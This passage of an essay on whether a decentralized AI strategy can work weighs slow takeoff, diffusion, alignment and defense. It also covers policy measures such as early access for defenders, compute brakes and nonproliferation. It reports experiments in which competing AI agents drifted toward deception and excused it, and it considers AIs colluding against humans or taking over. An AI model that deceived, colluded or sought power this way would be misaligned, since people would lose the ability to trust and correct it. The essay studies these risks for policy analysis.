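The author says one grabby lineage is enough, but that is true only if all the others together can't contain it. The defense condition implies that they can, at least at first. The author accepts this for the near term but doubts any defense could hold forever against whoever took other stars first. One reader replied that if defenders can make a region unconquerable, or not worth conquering, people who fall behind lose the rest of the universe but not their lives. Nobody knows whether such a defense is possible.

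Selection may not be necessary. The author describes playing *Factorio*, a video game in which a stranded traveler industrializes a planet that already has inhabitants. The author tried to spare them, then found that the only known oil lay inside one of their colonies. Leaving them alone meant a long search for oil elsewhere. A game is poor evidence, but the essay also cites the opium trade and the seizure of Native American land, in which people with ordinary human values took what they wanted from weaker groups. Another reader concluded from such cases that a large enough gap in power would ruin the weaker side, even if humans stayed in control and no AI ever evolved.

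### Does competition make AIs grabby?

So far, people mostly choose which AIs have successors. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, quoted in a discussion of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025), compares AIs to dogs. Dogs evolve, but breeders control their reproduction and select against aggression, so most dogs are meek. Developers and customers likewise reject chatbots that misbehave. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that developers select AI for usefulness, which tends to make it submissive and prone to flattery rather than domineering.

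This account fits commercial chatbots well, but a decentralized strategy weakens the breeder's control. Once capability has spread, thousands of people can modify and copy models for their own purposes, and ruthless models will serve some of those purposes better. When an AI designs its own successor, no human acts as the breeder.

Experiments suggest that competition can produce bad traits that nobody asked for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), AI agents competed blindly, with no opportunity to scheme, and new agents replaced those that went bankrupt. The population still developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against one another in 50 scenarios and revised their strategies as they went. Agents left to improve without guidance drifted toward deception even where honest strategies could still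 work, and they increasingly made excuses for it.

Deceptive agents don't always win. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies games in which each agent submits a program that its opponent can read. In a simulation of long-run competition based on one of these games, agents that maximized their own payoff did better than both cooperative and deceptive agents. This is less alarming than a win for deception, but it doesn't suggest that cooperation gives agents a competitive advantage.

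*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the problem mathematically, with human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. Selection can favor a mixture of behavior that benefits humans and behavior that serves the AI, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. But below a minimum "targeting accuracy", selection favors no alignment at all. The term presumably refers to how reliably human support reaches the AIs that deserve it. If so, mutual benefit would not be enough, because people would also have to be able to tell helpful AIs from the rest and still have something to offer them.

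### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose that leverage even if no AI seized anything. It starts from the observation that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Rob Wiblin that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get. He said Western states have treated citizens well for two or three centuries because educated citizens with political power made for stronger armies and richer economies.

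Each step toward losing that protection could look sensible. A company replaces its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and rivals that keep their staff lose business. The government then collects most of its revenue from AI profits instead of wages, so it depends less on voters' work and has less to fear from strikes. AIs produce most of what people read and watch, which shapes what people want. Officials hand decisions to AI because it decides faster and better than they do. By the end, people may still vote, but the institutions they vote for no longer depend on them.

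None of the strategy's defenses would stop this, because there is no attacker. It can also happen when the AIs are aligned in the narrow sense. The company's AI and the ministry's AI each faithfully serve their own institution, but nobody has told either of them to keep people in charge of the system as a whole.

Tom Davidson is unconvinced, and points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can live on capital when wages disappear. They would own the AIs, have AIs invest their money, and tax any income that AIs earned for themselves. They would also keep some control over the content of AI-made culture, because they would be buying it. He recognizes that this does little for people who own nothing. He thinks extreme concentration of power among humans is much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. He guesses that an outcome in which technical alignment is solved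 but everyone is still disempowered is about ten times less likely than such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

For a decentralized strategy, concentration is already a failure. Davidson's other main reply doesn't suit the strategy well either. He doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete themselves out of power, because such a small group, with truthful AI advisers, could agree to stop. Successful diffusion would make that group much larger. The world Davidson imagines when he tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment looks a lot like the one a decentralized strategy is meant to create. It has about 20 frontier companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. Firms in that world gain an edge by deploying AIs that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, and people adopt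 beliefs that excuse this.

He also argues that people could watch a gradual problem unfold and respond to it with AI's help. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that they would not. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

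In a decentralized world, people would correct problems through this kind of resistance. But the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, as Jedlička acknowledges, and a strike works only while an employer needs the strikers. People's power to reverse the process would shrink as it went on, so "wait and respond" is a much better plan for the first few years than for later ones. Serious unrest could also break the other conditions, for instance by giving a government a reason to take control of AI.

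### Accepting change, or muddling through

The economist Robin Hanson, whose ideas inspired much of the smooth-takeoff essay, broadly expects successors to replace us and doesn't regard that as a disaster. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that human-level AIs will be our descendants because we are giving them our habits and values, including laughter and law. He compares fearing them to banning space travel because people living in space would eventually outnumber those on Earth.

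In a later essay on changed values, Hanson argues against AI pessimists that if we can learn almost nothing from a mind's training about what it will eventually want, the same is true of any descendants changed by culture or selection, and we would have to fear our own great-grandchildren too. He also doubts that people can influence AIs only early on. There might be a long period in which people react to what AIs do and reward the behavior they like.

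That last point is a reason for hope if people still have rewards to give. The rest of Hanson's case redefines success more than it changes the forecast. A decentralized strategy is meant to get living people through the arrival of AI, and it doesn't help them that their replacements carry on some of their values. Hanson's 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion* explains that the conflict is so sharp because, when change speeds up and lifespans don't shrink, people live to see successors who are more powerful than they are and want different things.

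In the discussion of the smooth-takeoff essay, one reader defended muddling through, arguing that nobody can plan that far ahead. Someone who saw an industrial steam engine in 1712 might have predicted steam-powered mills and ships, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. Any detailed plan they made for a permanently good future would have failed, and the more of it people carried out, the more damage it would probably have done. The reader thought central control looked worse than muddling through, especially if it began now and nobody could escape it, but didn't claim that muddling through was likely to work.

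The essay's author agreed that such plans often backfire, but thought people could still rule some things out, such as life going on as before after the first steam train. The author also conceded that any plan they had for lasting safeguards involved some muddling through. The steam engine is a good argument against designing the final state of the world in advance, but a weaker one for trusting later generations to fix whatever goes wrong. The generations after 1712 kept their leverage because new machines still needed workers.

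### What would make the conditions last

Capable AIs might see where unrestrained competition leads and agree to limit it. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* says they probably could, and that this would be a solution. But they would have to make the deal while the AIs that still cared about anything people value were strong enough to enforce it. The deal would also have to include people, since AIs that can agree to restrain one another can also collude against humans.

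Deeper alignment would allow more time to reach such an agreement. If each generation of AI has a 99% chance of passing its concern for people on to the next, a lineage has slightly less than an even chance of keeping it for 72 generations. At 99.9% per generation, the chance is 93%. The AIs would need to care about the outcome themselves, or at least refuse to build successors that don't, because an AI that merely obeys its owner will build a grabby successor when told to. Existing safety training is far too easy to remove to ensure this.

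Even if most AIs were well aligned, they would need some way to deal with the exceptions. The smooth-takeoff essay argues that this takes something close to a god, powerful enough to police the universe and wise enough not to stop it from changing. That may be true across many star systems, where offenders are far away, but less is needed on Earth. A lineage that grows 10% faster than the others stops gaining ground if penalties cancel that advantage. Enforcers therefore don't have to destroy it, but they do have to find it, and nearly everyone has to take part in penalizing it.

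Another reader sketched a version for AIs that obey people. The AIs' owners would sign an enforceable pact forbidding anyone to order an AI to build hidden sites for making weapons or improving itself. The reader wasn't sure this was possible, and warned that without such a pact the most vicious owners would tend to win.

Lasting success therefore requires more than many actors each looking after themselves, though it probably doesn't require a single guardian. The actors need common rules that they can jointly enforce, and AIs whose values survive copying. They need both early, while grabby AIs still hold only a small share of all resources.

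## Can policy ease the tensions, or do without one of the conditions?

Policy can ease some of the tensions among the four conditions, but most measures help one condition and weaken another. Measures that need little central authority mostly give defenders extra weeks or months. Compensating for a condition that fails completely requires far more control over chips, laboratories or access to the strongest AI.

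| Measure | What it helps | What it weakens | Central authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing before a capability spreads | Defense | Nothing directly | Very little |
| Liability for owners of hacked equipment | Defense | Budgets of small defenders | Courts |
| Early access for defenders | Defense | Diffusion to everyone else | A company that picks the defenders |
| Delayed release or filtered training data | Defense | Diffusion | None, if developers volunteer |
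| Secrecy about cryptographic weaknesses | Defense | Diffusion of knowledge | Companies and a national government |
| Worldwide pause in computing | Slow takeoff, time for alignment | Diffusion, and defenders' own use of AI | International control of AI chips |
| US–China slowdown | Slow takeoff, time for alignment | Developers' freedom to compete | Two governments and their inspectors |
| Nonproliferation or monopoly | Substitutes for defense | Diffusion | A few states, or one authority |

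### Using the time before a capability spreads

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, addresses the worry that AI will make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons. One response is nonproliferation, keeping such AI out of most people's hands. Toner considers it "more realistic and less authoritarian" to make society harder to hurt during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability.

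In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling which systems exist and how they spread gets less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They recommend more work on adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Unlike most of the other measures, adaptation doesn't require slowing diffusion.

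An adaptation buffer is the time defenders have to prepare before open-weight models catch up with a new capability. It needs no enforcement, but nobody can guarantee how long it will last. Most defenders also can't use that time until somebody tells them about the capability. If open-weight models will catch up in six months and a company keeps its discovery quiet for three, the public has only three months to prepare. A rule requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities promptly would therefore help defenders without restricting anybody's use of AI.

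Some organizations won't use the time even if they have it. Buterin suggests making the owners or operators of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give every hospital and utility a reason to secure its machines, and courts alone could enforce it. A large company would probably respond by spending more on security. But a hospital with no security staff may be unable to respond, and a lawsuit afterward would leave it with less money. Buterin concedes that liability doesn't cover armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

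### Letting defenders in first

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program, lengthens the buffer for chosen defenders by giving them a model that the public can't use. It also delays public disclosure of the flaws they find. Glasswing's disclosure window is 90 days plus 45, as a reader of Astral Codex Ten noted. This total of about four and a half months is close to the short end of the four-to-seven-month lag that the UK's AI Security Institute measured for hacking ability.

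In an open letter in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others predicted more numerous and more complicated AI attacks within months, and urged people to use what they called the "defenders' window". Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) adds that OpenAI admitted that same week that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, so even a company with the best model can be slow to act on a warning.

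The hard part of the design is deciding how many defenders to include. One reason to include more volunteers and hospitals is that early access has so far helped them much less than it has helped large software makers. But every new partner gives attackers another way to reach the model. Suppose each partner has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker use the model, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. Over four months, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 50 partners and 86% with 500. Anthropic can cut off an account that it catches, so such a leak would do less damage than a stolen copy of the model. Even so, a program large enough to reach every water utility would be hard to distinguish from a public release.

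Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender, and with Glasswing that is a private company with commercial interests and a home government. A foreign hospital or a rival's security team that it turns down may have nowhere to appeal. Several companies running separate programs would ease this problem, because a defender rejected by one could ask another.

### Holding models back, or training them on less

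Z.ai was less restrictive with GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at hacking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company launched the model on its own servers and withheld the parameters for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

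Two weeks is long enough to discover that a model is dangerous, but not long enough to do much about it. The median organization in the Moody's study took 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers were already using. The delay also didn't keep the model from the public, since customers could pay to use it throughout. But during those two weeks, Z.ai could watch what customers did and cut off their access.

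A longer delay would help much only if other developers waited too, because the lag ends when the first developer publishes. Suppose three open-weight developers would match a new capability after five, six and nine months. If the fastest one waits two extra months, the lag rises only from five months to six, because the second developer then publishes first. The developer that waited has delayed its release by two months to give defenders one more month to prepare.

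Developers also can't always tell in advance which models to hold back. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them improved more than the company had aimed for. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, up from 24.4% for the previous model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on August 17 that open-weight models this skilled would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

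Other results were less alarming. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, never carried out the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off. A rule that delayed every open-weight model equally would therefore have held back Kimi K3 for little benefit.

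Moonshot tried to remove hacking skills from its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by taking cyberattack material out of its training. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering undid about a sixth of the improvement.

The filter may matter more than that in a long attack. If an intrusion took five steps, each with a chance of success equal to the test score, it would succeed 61% of the time without the filter and 35% with it. With the previous model, it would succeed 0.4% of the time. Test scores aren't success rates for the steps of an attack, but the comparison shows that the filter removes some of the new danger and leaves most of it in place.

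This result is much weaker than the one filtering produced in biology. The GLM-5.3 scores suggest one reason is that a model that practices on large amounts of code can learn to exploit flaws without reading about attacks. Any ability the filter does remove is also unavailable to a volunteer who wants to test her own program.

### Keeping discoveries secret

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

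Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that by December their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies restricted access to the findings instead of publishing them, and withheld their methods and exact discovery dates. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

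The difference between July and December suggests a sensible rule of publishing a flaw when nobody relies on the broken system and keeping it secret when everybody does. Secrecy does defenders relatively little harm here because replacement standards already exist. They were designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses, so a bank can switch to them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. If a flaw had no ready replacement, the same secrecy would leave defenders with no way to respond.

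Secrecy delays others only for a limited time, as the companies acknowledge. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They now plan to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the US government had been discussing the problem since the summer. If others needed four to seven months from August to catch up, they would do so between December 2026 and March 2027, possibly before the companies had finished protecting themselves. That range is the lag for hacking, however, and nobody has measured one for mathematics like this.

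Because of the secrecy, most organizations lost part of their buffer. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes, issued its public warning only in December. The companies are withholding the discovery dates, so outsiders can't work out how much time those organizations lost.

VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that it isn't clear whether all of them did. The NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and sometimes delays them. The administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the government's handling of the cryptography problem. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the rules under consideration include security clearances for sensitive cryptography research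 and limits on what commercial users can do.

This may be good for defense, but it isn't decentralized. One government and a handful of companies decide what everyone else is allowed to know about the security of their own data. Foreign governments and American hospitals have to take the NSA's advice on trust. And since nobody publishes the reasons for rejecting a model, outsiders can't tell whether a rejection was prudent or a result of favoritism.

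### An emergency brake on computing power

Buterin would prefer to rely on liability. If he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

His most developed version puts a secure chip in industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware keeps running only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures work for every device, so the bodies can't switch off one country's computers and spare another's, or quietly exempt an army. Until the bodies withhold their signatures, developers would barely notice the system, and inspectors could check machines at random.

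Since all three bodies must sign for the machines to keep running, any one of them can stop the machines. Suppose each body has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure to keep signing during an emergency. If they decide independently, the chance that all three give in is 0.8%. If two signatures were enough, the chance that the machines keep running would be about 10%.

Requiring every body to sign makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body has a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, because of a dispute or a technical fault, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is 14%. If only two signatures were required, it would be about 0.02%. Any one body could also threaten to stop the world's AI for other reasons, although a shutdown would hurt its own backers too.

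Locks that can switch off chips during a pause would take years to install, since existing chips don't have them. Suppose the world's computing capacity doubled every year, every new chip had a lock, and nobody retired the old chips. It would take 3.3 years before the locks could switch off 90% of capacity, and 6.6 years for 99%. A government that waits for clear signs of danger before installing the locks will probably be too late.

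Better methods would then make the pause less effective over time. In image recognition, researchers halved the computing power needed for a given accuracy every nine months. At that rate, after two years a developer could do with 10% of its computers what had once taken about 63% of them, and with 1% what had once taken about 6%. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers test new ideas on the same computers. Still, Buterin calls both liability and the brake stopgaps, because whatever runs on a supercomputer today will likely run on a laptop in five years.

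A pause would slow AI development if takeoff hadn't been slow by itself, and would give alignment researchers time. But it would take away most of the AI that defenders run in data centers. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, so a company in Hugging Face's position might have nothing to investigate an attack with. Attackers would lose the same tools, and whether defenders would be better off overall depends on how many defenses people had installed beforehand. Filters and patches would keep working through a pause, but an AI security system that runs in a data center might not.

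### Is a strategy with a brake still decentralized?

Policy can ease the tensions in ordinary times. The three bodies' only power would be to decide jointly whether the machines run. They couldn't choose which company wins, read anyone's data or tell a hospital which model to use. That is much less power than a guardian would have, and splitting it three ways makes it harder to abuse.

If the plan works in an emergency only because three institutions use the brake in time, then everyone's safety depends on those institutions, whatever the arrangement was beforehand. The brake also requires some centralization before anyone uses it. Chipmakers have to build in the lock, governments have to admit inspectors, and some authority has to choose the three bodies and replace one that fails. A strategy can still be called decentralized if it includes a brake as insurance, but if its planners expect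 to need the brake, it is better described as a mixed strategy, in which many actors protect against ordinary threats and a few control the pace of AI.

Buterin would presumably answer that the terms matter more than the label. He objects to a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then force China to limit its computers. Buterin thinks this could combine the flaws of a race with those of centralization. If the world has to limit people, he would rather limit everyone equally and do the hard work of getting them to cooperate.

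### If defense can't keep pace

A two-year pause doesn't help much if defense will lose anyway. The remaining options all restrict who can build or use dangerous AI.

Kokotajlo wants countries to coordinate in governing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He grants that this is "one hegemon", but only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. He thinks it could work even if offense generally beats defense, as he believes it does for AI. Noah Weinberger, a commenter on that discussion, pointed out that the comparison has a weakness because the United States and China, the two countries a treaty would most need to bind, can each veto any Security Council resolution.

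In July 2026 Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, published a fuller proposal called Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal, in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners. In the plan, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it, the two countries ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both comply, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of alignment work. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries and force AI laboratories to be more transparent.

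Plan A is therefore closer to a decentralized strategy than its reliance on two governments suggests. It puts the pace of development under central control and tries to use the extra years to spread everything else. Even with the slowdown, the scenario has explosive economic growth, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Most people would have lost the leverage of being needed by an employer, so spreading power would depend on the two governments keeping their commitments.

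Many Astral Codex Ten readers distrusted whoever would enforce it. One asked who would set the permitted rate of progress, and what would stop them from creating artificial scarcity for their own profit. The same reader imagined immigration agents with a bigger budget hunting for illegal data centers. Another replied that shutting down a data center and sending its staff home does much less harm than detaining and deporting people. That is true of the raids, but the first reader worried more about what else an agency with those powers might do.

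As a compromise, a reader who doubts that AI will transform much said he would support some level of international agreement once AI pushed annual economic growth above 10%, pushed unemployment above 20%, or caused security threats far worse than those of 2026. Agreeing on such thresholds in advance would avoid a needless slowdown if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. But an AI developed in secret could become dangerous before it affected growth or unemployment.

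*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter policy, with legal bans on dangerous research as well as inspections. Scher and colleagues believe it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but might work less well as AI and the methods for developing it advance. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

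### Nonproliferation and monopoly

Nonproliferation leaves the strongest AI with several states and keeps it from terrorists and other rogue actors. One version relies on a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert hacking and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centers. Supporters think the AI superpowers already deter each other this way, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

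States would check one another here, much as many actors do in a decentralized strategy. But this depends on cyber defenses failing. If AI made data centers nearly impossible to hack, as Buterin wants everyone's computers to be, covert sabotage would stop working. Rivals would then have to choose between bombing a data center and letting the project go ahead. Better cyber defenses would therefore make this kind of deterrence more dangerous.

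Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for keeping a technology from spreading. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that this involved a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. AI chips are the nearest equivalent, but controlling them mainly limits who can train a model. Once someone publishes the model's parameters, chip controls cannot recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by an Astral Codex Ten reader, add that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate markets and so worsen the risks of AI as an ordinary technology. They conclude that "the tension is inescapable".

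Supporters of a monopoly argue that a single cheap weapon with no defense would be enough to defeat decentralization. Training costs keep falling, so a government that lets AI spread early will need increasingly invasive enforcement later. Supporters expect the United States and China to take over the first laboratories that build superintelligence, then use their head start to keep everyone else from building it. Ordinary people would still get AI, including superhuman medical researchers, but only versions that the central authority had checked and could monitor.

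Supporters recognize that this leaves everyone else at the mercy of a few rulers, but think it might turn out all right. In a world of such abundance, it would cost almost nothing to give everybody a very good life, so only a few of the rulers would have to care. If each of ten rulers had an independent 10% chance of caring enough, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. But rulers tend to come from the same institutions and to choose one another, so the chances are not independent.

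Other rulers might also want to get rid of everyone they regard as a burden. Supporters answer that the generous rulers could deter them by threatening retaliation with weapons that nobody can stop, as North Korea deters the United States. That would recreate the original danger on a smaller scale, because several people could each cause a catastrophe. People who live well on their rulers' generosity would also have no way to remove those rulers.

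### Would a center be safer?

Buterin's main objection to such plans is that "the center is often itself the source of risk". His example is Covid, where he says that research funded by several major governments may have started the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne, and that coercive measures provoked a lasting backlash. The claim about the pandemic's origin is still in dispute. The point about airborne spread is stronger, and it bears directly on his own plans for cleaner air. When a central body makes a mistake like that, many countries follow it.

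The objection is strongest against a monopoly, which has no outside body to correct it, and against secret regulation, which nobody outside can check. It is weaker against the three-signature brake, which Buterin designed so that no army could get an exemption. The objection also doesn't show that many centers are safer than one. If some weapon can't be stopped, a fallible authority could still be better than a thousand groups with access to it.

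*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) weighs a narrower version of this choice. A single AGI project would probably need heavy US government involvement. It could pool resources, give spies fewer targets and end racing among Western companies. It might also limit innovation and give a few people enormous power. It could either ease or intensify the race with China. A faster American project might open a lead so wide that racing seemed pointless, or frighten China into speeding up.

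The research group Forethought finds it very unclear whether one project or several would be better, and tentatively guesses that one would be worse because of the concentration of power. It labels its analysis a rough research note.

Their uncertainty is easy to reproduce with made-up numbers. Suppose each project has an independent chance of building an AI that takes over the world. Suppose also that the probability that the people in charge seize power is 30% if there is one project and 5% if there are five.

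| Chance that a project's AI takes over | Total risk with one project | Total risk with five projects |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 26% |
| 10% | 37% | 44% |

Five projects are safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second, so the answer depends on how hard alignment is. If the projects tend to fail together because they use similar methods, adding projects raises the risk by less. Separate projects could also learn from one another's mistakes, or make more mistakes by racing one another.

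Because the answer is so uncertain, Forethought recommends work that would improve the outcome under either arrangement, instead of pushing for a single project. Examples include strong security against theft and rules that stop a project's leaders from secretly making its AI loyal to themselves.

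## How likely are all four conditions together, compared with each alone?

All four conditions together can't be more likely than the least likely of them, and are probably much less likely. If each has a 60% chance of holding and none affects the others, the chance of all four is 13%. But the conditions do affect one another, so even if each has a 60% chance, the chance of all four could be anywhere from zero to 60%. These percentages are illustrative, as are any later ones not attributed to a named forecaster.

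### The highest and lowest possible answers

If takeoff is slow in 60 of 100 equally likely futures, all four conditions can hold in at most 60, because slow takeoff is one of the four. The same reasoning applies to the other three, so the joint probability, the chance that all four hold together, can't exceed the probability of the least likely one.

The probability that all four conditions hold is lowest when their failures overlap as little as possible. If each condition has an 80% chance, each fails in 20 of 100 equally likely futures. With no overlap, at least one condition fails in 80 futures, and all four hold in the other 20. At 60%, each condition fails in 40 futures, so the failures can cover all 100 and the lowest joint probability is zero. In general, the lowest joint probability is the sum of the four probabilities minus 3, or zero if that is negative.

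If the conditions are independent, learning that one holds does not change the probability of the others, and the probability that all four hold is the product of their individual probabilities.

| Chance of each condition | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 13% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| Three at 90%, one at 30% | 0% | 22% | 30% |

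In the last row, making the three strong conditions certain would raise the chance of all four holding only to 30%, because all four together can't be more likely than defense alone. The four probabilities would have to average at least 87.5% to guarantee at least an even chance that all four hold, however the conditions interact.

### A shared cause and a conflict

Several conditions may depend on the same fact. If AI progress consists of many small steps, with no single decisive discovery, takeoff would be slow, rivals could copy each step, developers could learn from small mistakes, and defenders could see new attacks coming.

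Suppose this is true in half of possible worlds, where each condition has a 90% chance, and false in the other half, where each has a 30% chance. Each condition still has a 60% chance overall. If the conditions are independent within each half, all four hold 66% of the time in the favorable half and 0.8% of the time in the other. The average is 33%, about two and a half times what it would be if the conditions were independent overall.

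A conflict has the opposite effect. Suppose defense succeeds 40% of the time if diffusion is fast and 90% of the time if it isn't. With a 60% chance of fast diffusion, defense still has a 60% chance overall (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9). But the joint probability uses the 40% figure, because all four conditions include fast diffusion. If the other two conditions are independent and each has a 60% chance, the joint probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 8.6%.

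Both effects can occur at once. In the shared-cause example, the first three conditions all hold 38% of the time. If defense succeeded in only a third of those cases because attackers had the same AI, the probability of all four conditions would fall back to 13%.

### How the six pairs are linked

| Pair | Direction of the link | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff and fast diffusion | Mixed | Followers have longer to catch up, but slow adoption can hold back both takeoff and diffusion |
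| Slow takeoff and easy alignment | Mostly helpful | Developers can learn from each generation of AI before building the next |
| Slow takeoff and defense | Mostly helpful | Defenders face fewer new kinds of attack at once |
| Fast diffusion and easy alignment | Mostly harmful | Developers with close rivals have less time for safety work |
| Fast diffusion and defense | Mostly harmful | Attackers get the same AI sooner, though so do defenders without early access |
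| Easy alignment and defense | Mixed | Defenders can trust AI with important systems, but attackers get dependable help too |

Slow takeoff mostly makes the other conditions easier to meet, while fast diffusion mostly makes them harder. Evidence for slow takeoff should therefore raise the joint probability more than equally strong evidence for fast diffusion. In the conflict example, learning for certain that diffusion is fast raises the joint probability from 8.6% to 14%. If the conditions were independent, it would raise it from 13% to 22%.

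Knowing exactly how likely each pair of conditions is to hold wouldn't tell us how likely they all are to hold together. Suppose a society has the money and attention to manage any two of fast diffusion, easy alignment and defense, but never all three. Suppose also that four futures are equally likely, one for each pair it could manage and one in which it manages none. Each condition then holds in half of the futures and each pair in a quarter, as if the conditions were independent, yet all three never hold together.

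Convergence Analysis uses the term "combination effects" for results that appear only when people consider several features of the future together. In its example, someone might prefer that human-level AI arrive in 20 years rather than 5, but prefer 5 if alignment turned out to be easy.

### Estimating one condition at a time

The chain rule gives the right joint probability however the conditions are linked. It multiplies four numbers:

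1. The chance of a slow takeoff.
2. The chance of fast diffusion, given a slow takeoff.
3. The chance of easy alignment, given a slow takeoff and fast diffusion.
4. The chance that defense keeps pace, given the other three.

In the shared-cause example, these numbers are 60%, 75%, 84% and 88%. They rise because each condition that holds makes it more likely that we are in the favorable half of worlds. Their product is 33%, as before.

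For the real conditions, the numbers need not rise. The table gives three sets of guesses.

| Condition, given those above it | Pessimist | Middle | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Fast diffusion | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Easy alignment | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Defense keeps pace | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| All four | 0.9% | 7% | 29% |

The middle column starts at 60% for a slow takeoff because AI progress has sped up without a sudden jump so far. Diffusion gets 70% because open-weight models are only months behind, although companies' unreleased models and slow adoption by defenders count against it. Alignment gets 50% because a slow takeoff gives developers practice, but close rivals press them to hurry. Defense gets 35% because browser makers are keeping up but hospitals aren't, and few buildings have the air filters that would slow an engineered virus.

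Quite different numbers are defensible, but even the optimist, who thinks every step is more likely than not, gets an overall probability below one in three. For an even chance overall, four equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 84%.

Estimating the conditions in a different order is a useful check, because the order can't change the product. In the middle column, the chance of both slow takeoff and fast diffusion is 42%. Someone who also thinks fast diffusion has a 60% chance overall must then put the chance of slow takeoff given fast diffusion at 70%. If that seems too high, they have to change one of their other estimates.

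### Why a good story sounds too likely

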